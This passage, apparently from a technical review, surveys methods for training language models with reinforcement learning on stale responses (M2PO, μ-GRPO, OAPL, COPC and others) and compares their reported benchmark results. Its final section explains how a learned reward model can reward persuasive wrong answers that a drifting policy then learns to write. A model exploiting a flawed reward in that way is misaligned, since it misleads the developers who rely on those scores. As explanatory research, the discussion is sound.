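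Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested TETPO with lags drawn at random from 1 to 32 updates, using three seeds and five mathematics benchmarks. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, TETPO averaged 44.4%, compared with 42.3% for M2PO, which drops tokens with extreme ratios, and 34.2% for GRPO. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, TETPO averaged 18.5% and the best alternative averaged 16.2%. These are useful gains over methods that face the same lag, but the team did not include an on-policy run to measure how much accuracy was still lost to the lag, and they did not compare TETPO with VCPO.

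The weights in this experiment were also approximate. The sampler excluded unlikely tokens before each draw, but the recorded probabilities didn't account for that exclusion. The ESS guarantee still holds for approximate weights, but they don't correspond exactly to a policy between the old and new ones.

### How far the one-half threshold generalises

The threshold is based on a single crossing in one model on one task. Li, Zhou and Lan kept it at 0.5 in every DLC run, so there is no evidence that 0.4 or 0.7 would work worse. The responses had at most 377 tokens, far fewer than in most reasoning work.

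Step 11 does not generalise. In the Llama experiments by Song and colleagues, unstable runs collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$, however often the sampler received new parameters. Qwen3-8B took twice as many updates to collapse at the same learning rates. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, so a method that has been stable for only 40 steps may still collapse later.

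Results on the larger model, Qwen3-8B, give mixed support for the threshold. In single runs with the stale sampler, capped weights finished at 6.2 times the noise floor but still reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for DLC and 51.8% for capped weights with centering. Score centering had a deviation of 89 and an accuracy of 51.4%, so a large distance from on-policy training did not always mean a worse model. With one run per method, differences of two percentage points aren't enough to rank the methods.

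The threshold may also matter less with ordinary lag. Li, Zhou and Lan ran the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a sampler at most four versions behind. Capped weights alone reached 52.9%, compared with 56.8% for on-policy training and 55.9% for DLC without an extra rule. A variant of DLC that regenerated every response whose ESS fraction was below one half replaced only 0.3% of responses and reached 55.3%.

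The same ESS fraction can also mean different things in different systems. For the task with tool calls, Huang and colleagues measured a whole-response ESS fraction of 0.55 in on-policy training, before any deliberate lag. A limit of one half on that measure would leave almost no room for the sampler to fall behind. VCPO divides the ESS fraction by its on-policy value, which at least separates the effect of lag from the error present at the start. For token-level ratios, one half is a reasonable first setting, but developers would need to test it on their own model, learning rate and response length.

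## Learning from very old responses

In several of the experiments described so far, a fairly short lag damaged training. But since late 2025, three research groups have trained language models on responses up to hundreds of updates old, and these models mostly matched or beat models trained on nearly fresh responses. These results are consistent with the overlap calculations. They show that age in updates is a poor measure of drift, and that training can succeed with far less overlap than is needed to estimate a policy's average reward.

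### Fast learning before a collapse

In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) stored each response for at least 256 updates and then trained on it once. With GRPO and the usual clip, raising the lag from 0 to 256 updates slowed learning and lowered final accuracy. Without the clip, the model at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as on fresh data, and then collapsed. The old responses evidently still held useful information that the clip was discarding.

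On a model with 32 billion parameters, only 1.22% of tokens were clipped at a lag of 256, compared with 0.05% on nearly fresh data. But the clipped tokens were often important. In a sample of 90 million tokens, those with ratios furthest from 1 tended to be where the model had several plausible continuations, and the clip often affected words such as "Thus" and "verify" that begin or connect steps of reasoning.

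Their method, M2PO, replaces the limit on each token with a limit on the batch average of the squared log ratio:

$$M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log w_i)^2 \le 0.04.$$

If the average is too high, M2PO drops the tokens with the largest values until the rest meet the limit. It considers only tokens that the update would push further from the sampling policy. If these tokens all had a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.22, M2PO would keep them all, whereas PPO's clip would exclude them from the update.

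This limits the second moment of the logarithms of the importance weights, although the abstract describes it as a limit on the second moment of the weights themselves. A token with a ratio of 100 adds 10,000 to the sum of squared weights but only 21 to the sum of squared logs. Zheng and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence is at most $R^2M_2$ if every ratio lies between $1/R$ and $R$. This bound guarantees a token-level ESS fraction of at least 86% for $R = 2$, but only 0.25% for $R = 100$.

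The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks. The "fresh" responses were up to three updates old.

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, lag 256 | GSPO, lag 256 | M2PO, lag 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | – | 55.1 |
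| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

M2PO on old data beat GRPO on fresh data for five of the six models. Old data is unlikely to be better than fresh data, so M2PO's looser limit probably helps with both. A fairer test of staleness would compare M2PO on old data with M2PO on fresh data.

The policy can also drift only slightly per token over 256 updates. If the log ratios are Gaussian, an $M_2$ of 0.04 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats per token and a token-level ESS fraction of 96%, far above the one-half threshold. Over 1,000 tokens, the same drift adds up to 20 nats, and the ESS fraction for whole responses is about $4\times10^{-18}$, far too low to estimate the new policy's average reward. Training requires only updates that tend to raise the reward, and token-level ratios can provide these even when whole-response weights are useless.

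### Where the collapse begins

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went further and made 1,024 updates on each large batch of responses, so the last update used responses that were 1,023 updates old. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped improving early with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. A range of 0 to 5 restored the fast early learning, but the run collapsed midway.

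Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens with a negative advantage fell sharply. With a lower limit of 0, the clip never stops a negative update, so the policy can keep suppressing the same old responses. Tian and colleagues call a token a trigger if it has a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. They tested which updates they had to remove to keep training stable, and found that removing only the triggers did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first trigger in the same response did.

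Suppose an old response with a wrong answer begins with a step that the current policy is 10,000 times less likely to take. The next 500 tokens may still be about as likely as before once that step is taken, so their own ratios are close to 1. GRPO then lowers their probabilities at nearly full strength, even though the current policy almost never reaches that text. The first step itself contributes little to the update, because its tiny ratio makes its gradient tiny.

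A whole-response weight would include the factor of 0.0001 and would normally make the response negligible. The harm therefore comes from the token-level shortcut, which ignores how likely the current policy is to reach each token. An ESS calculated from single-token ratios could easily miss the problem, since one tiny ratio among thousands hardly changes it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) offers some support for this explanation of the harm, reporting that its method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by 1.4 points when trained on older data.

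The remedy, μ-GRPO, keeps the range of 0 to 5 and drops any response that has a negative advantage and contains a trigger. It checks again at every update, so a response can return if its ratios recover. Across the five models, this removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average. Even with this filter, removing the upper limit of 5 lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 48.0% to 43.6%.

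The next table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks after 4,096 updates, with the number of updates per batch in the column headings.

| Model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours: GRPO at 4 / μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 / 18.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 20.5 / 12.4 |
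| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 / 25.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 61.9 / 51.3 |

μ-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four models and lost about two points on Qwen3 8B. The abstract gives a speedup of about 2, but the average over the table is 1.53. The largest speedup, 2.2, came from the one model that lost accuracy, and the other four average 1.35. On coding problems, μ-GRPO scored 38.6% and GRPO 39.3%, and training took 46 hours instead of 99.

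In the μ-GRPO runs, the learning rate times the number of updates per batch was about $10^{-3}$. Song and colleagues saw Llama models of similar size collapse at less than 1/300 of that value, and every random seed failed in the same batch. The collapse point must therefore depend heavily on the training method.

### Regression without importance weights

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid importance weights altogether. Their method, OAPL, starts from the KL-penalised objective with the sampling policy as the reference. The best policy for that objective, $\pi^*$, satisfies

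$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y)-V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

OAPL trains the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on the old responses. The equation holds for every response, so the old ones need no reweighting. The average in $V^*$ is defined over the sampling policy's responses, so it does not go out of date either.

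Suppose the old policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.36$, $V^*$ is 0.5 and the best policy solves the problem 80% of the time. When the policy reaches that rate, correct responses are four times as likely as under the old policy, the two sides are equal, and training on the old responses no longer changes the policy.

The experiments departed from this theory by using a $\beta$ of 1 to calculate $V^*$ and 0.001 on the left-hand side. For the same problem, the target log ratio for a correct response becomes about 700 nats, which is usually unreachable because no probability can exceed 1. A drift of 100 nats reduces the push on a correct response only from about 0.70 to 0.60. So in practice OAPL probably behaved much like a policy gradient without importance weights and with a mild pull towards the sampling policy.

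Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, updating the sampler every 50 steps. Over three runs, OAPL scored higher on AIME, HMMT and BRUMO problems than GRPO with importance weights and a sampler at most one step behind. OAPL also remained stable with 100 steps between sampler updates.

For coding, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with OAPL on responses generated only twice, about 400 updates apart. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same base with a version of GRPO, although DeepCoder scored lower in this evaluation than the 60.6% its developers had reported. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000. These comparisons show that old data can support strong results, but they don't measure how much the data's age hurts performance, because the algorithm also differed.

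*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that do not generate text from left to right, and reports stable training with 24 updates per batch. Its importance weights compare a fixed target with the sampling policy, so they do not grow as the trained policy drifts.

### Staleness still costs accuracy

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every run made the same number of updates and used the same number of problems per update, so the runs differed mainly in the age of their responses. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems fell as the number of updates per batch rose, for GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant. It also fell with the paper's own correction, although each corrected run was more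 accurate than its uncorrected counterpart.

That correction, selective importance sampling, accepts each token with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio in the vocabulary. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1 and the others keep their ratio. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves the gradient estimate unbiased, but their proof covers only the accepted tokens. In the three-response example, response C has the largest ratio, so the method would always accept it and cut its weight from 5 to 1. The weights would then average 0.64 instead of 1. The method's gains may therefore come from making the weights more even.

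Training with 16 updates per batch hurt, whereas μ-GRPO tolerated 1,024. The clip explains at least part of the difference, since ordinary GRPO also lost 4 to 9 points at 1,024 updates. When Tian and colleagues used μ-GRPO throughout on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 47.7% with 4 updates per batch, 47.3% with 512 and 48.0% with 1,024, but fell to 46.1% with 2,048 and 45.7% with 4,096. On this model, at least, accuracy drops only after more than 1,000 updates, and occasional fresh responses are enough to prevent the drop.

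These studies may hide some of the harm from training on old responses because of how they choose their final scores. The M2PO and μ-GRPO experiments report the version of each model that did best on the test benchmarks, and the OAPL experiments also use peak scores. A run that peaked and then declined would keep its peak score, so the results are better evidence of how good a model can become on old data than of how long it stays good.

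### A correct reward with an outdated advantage

When rewards come from checking answers, they don't become less reliable as responses age. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether the policy wrote it in the last batch or 1,000 updates ago. But its importance weight and advantage change as the policy changes.

In the earlier example, the old policy solved the problem 20% of the time. If the current policy solves it 80% of the time, the advantage of a correct response falls from 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and that of a wrong response falls from −0.2 to −0.8. GRPO calculates its baseline from the old group of responses, so it would still treat a correct response as a rare success.

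The effect of this error depends on the weights. If we treat all correct responses as one action and all wrong responses as another, their exact weights are 4 and 0.25. The true gradient with respect to the log odds of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table gives the average estimate of this gradient from old responses.

| Weights for correct and wrong responses | Old baseline | Current baseline |
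|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.25 (exact) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 0.25 (capped at 2) | 0.096 | 0.144 |
| 1 and 1 (no weighting) | 0.16 | 0.52 |

With exact weights, an outdated baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. With capped weights, updating the baseline removes most of the error. With no weights, updating only the baseline makes the estimate more than three times too large, and almost all of the estimate comes from wrong responses, which the current policy seldom writes. The 0.16 in the bottom row matches the true gradient only by coincidence. If the current policy solved the problem 95% of the time, the true gradient would be 0.0475, but the unweighted estimate with the old baseline would still be 0.16.

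An outdated baseline may protect training. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BAPO* that samples with negative advantages dominate the gradient when the data is old. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) concluded that a simple off-policy method benefits from emphasising high rewards more than low ones, which a lower baseline does. As a policy improves, its old average reward falls below its current one, so using the old average as the baseline shifts the emphasis toward high rewards. This may be one reason training on old responses works as well as it does.

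### Correcting the advantage and the ratio together

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this problem advantage staleness and correct it token by token. In their actor–critic method, a second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each partial response. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in that prediction when the policy adds token $t$, with the actual reward replacing the prediction at the end. The usual advantage of a token adds up its own change and all later ones. COPC also multiplies each later change by that token's clipped ratio, $\bar w_j$:

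$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t}\bar w_j\,\delta_j.$$

This correction gives more weight to continuations that the current policy favours. Without clipping, the critic's predictions would settle at the current policy's average rewards, but clipping makes them settle at those of a policy between the old and current ones. If a single token decides whether the answer is correct, and its probability has risen from 20% to 80%, then with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 the prediction rises only from 20% to 27%. If the same improvement comes from small changes in many tokens, clipping has little effect, so the correction is almost complete.

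COPC also discards the direct update from any token whose ratio falls outside a chosen range. With that rule in place, adding the advantage correction raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% on mathematics with tool use and from 40.8% to 44.6% on questions that require a search engine. The best competing methods scored 48.3% and 41.8%, respectively. One of the seven search benchmarks accounted for over 40% of the search gain, so the typical improvement was smaller than the average suggests. On the 2025 AIME problems, final accuracy was similar at lags from 8 to 64 updates, and the correction added about 1% to the time per step.

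The two corrections also interacted, as they do in the example. A weaker advantage correction gave better accuracy when the limit on ratios was strict, and a stronger one did when the limit was loose. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the two corrections together.

GRPO has no critic, so it can't use this correction directly. It could weight the old group's rewards by the whole-response ratios, which would recover the current average of 80% in a large enough group. But with eight responses, there is a 17% chance that the old policy produced no correct answer. The weighted average would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing about the problem from that group.

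### Why learned rewards are different

The tasks in these experiments all have answers that a program can check, and the checker applies the same rule even if the policy starts to write a new kind of solution. Checkers can be wrong, for example when faulty code passes an incomplete set of tests, but they do not become less accurate just because the policy has drifted from earlier training data.

A learned reward model can mistakenly reward a wrong answer. Suppose that 1% of the old policy's responses to a problem contain a persuasive wrong answer. If a checker gives that answer a reward of 0 and the old policy's average reward is 0.2, the answer's advantage is −0.2, so training makes it rarer. If a reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1, the average rises to 0.21 and the answer's advantage is 0.79, the same as a correct answer's. Exact importance weights and an up-to-date baseline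 would not help, because they would only give a better estimate of the wrong reward.

The changes that help a policy learn from old responses could make this error worse. μ-GRPO lets a token become five times as likely before clipping stops further increases. Both μ-GRPO and OAPL also omit the KL penalty that would keep the policy closer to the initial one.

Long gaps between batches also delay the discovery of a mistake. The old responses come from a policy closer to the label policy, so their scores may look fairly accurate while the current policy learns to write something quite different. With μ-GRPO's schedule, the reward model scores new responses only after 1,024 updates. A developer using such a schedule in RLHF would need to sample the current policy much more often and have people check some of the responses, even if training did not need the new data.
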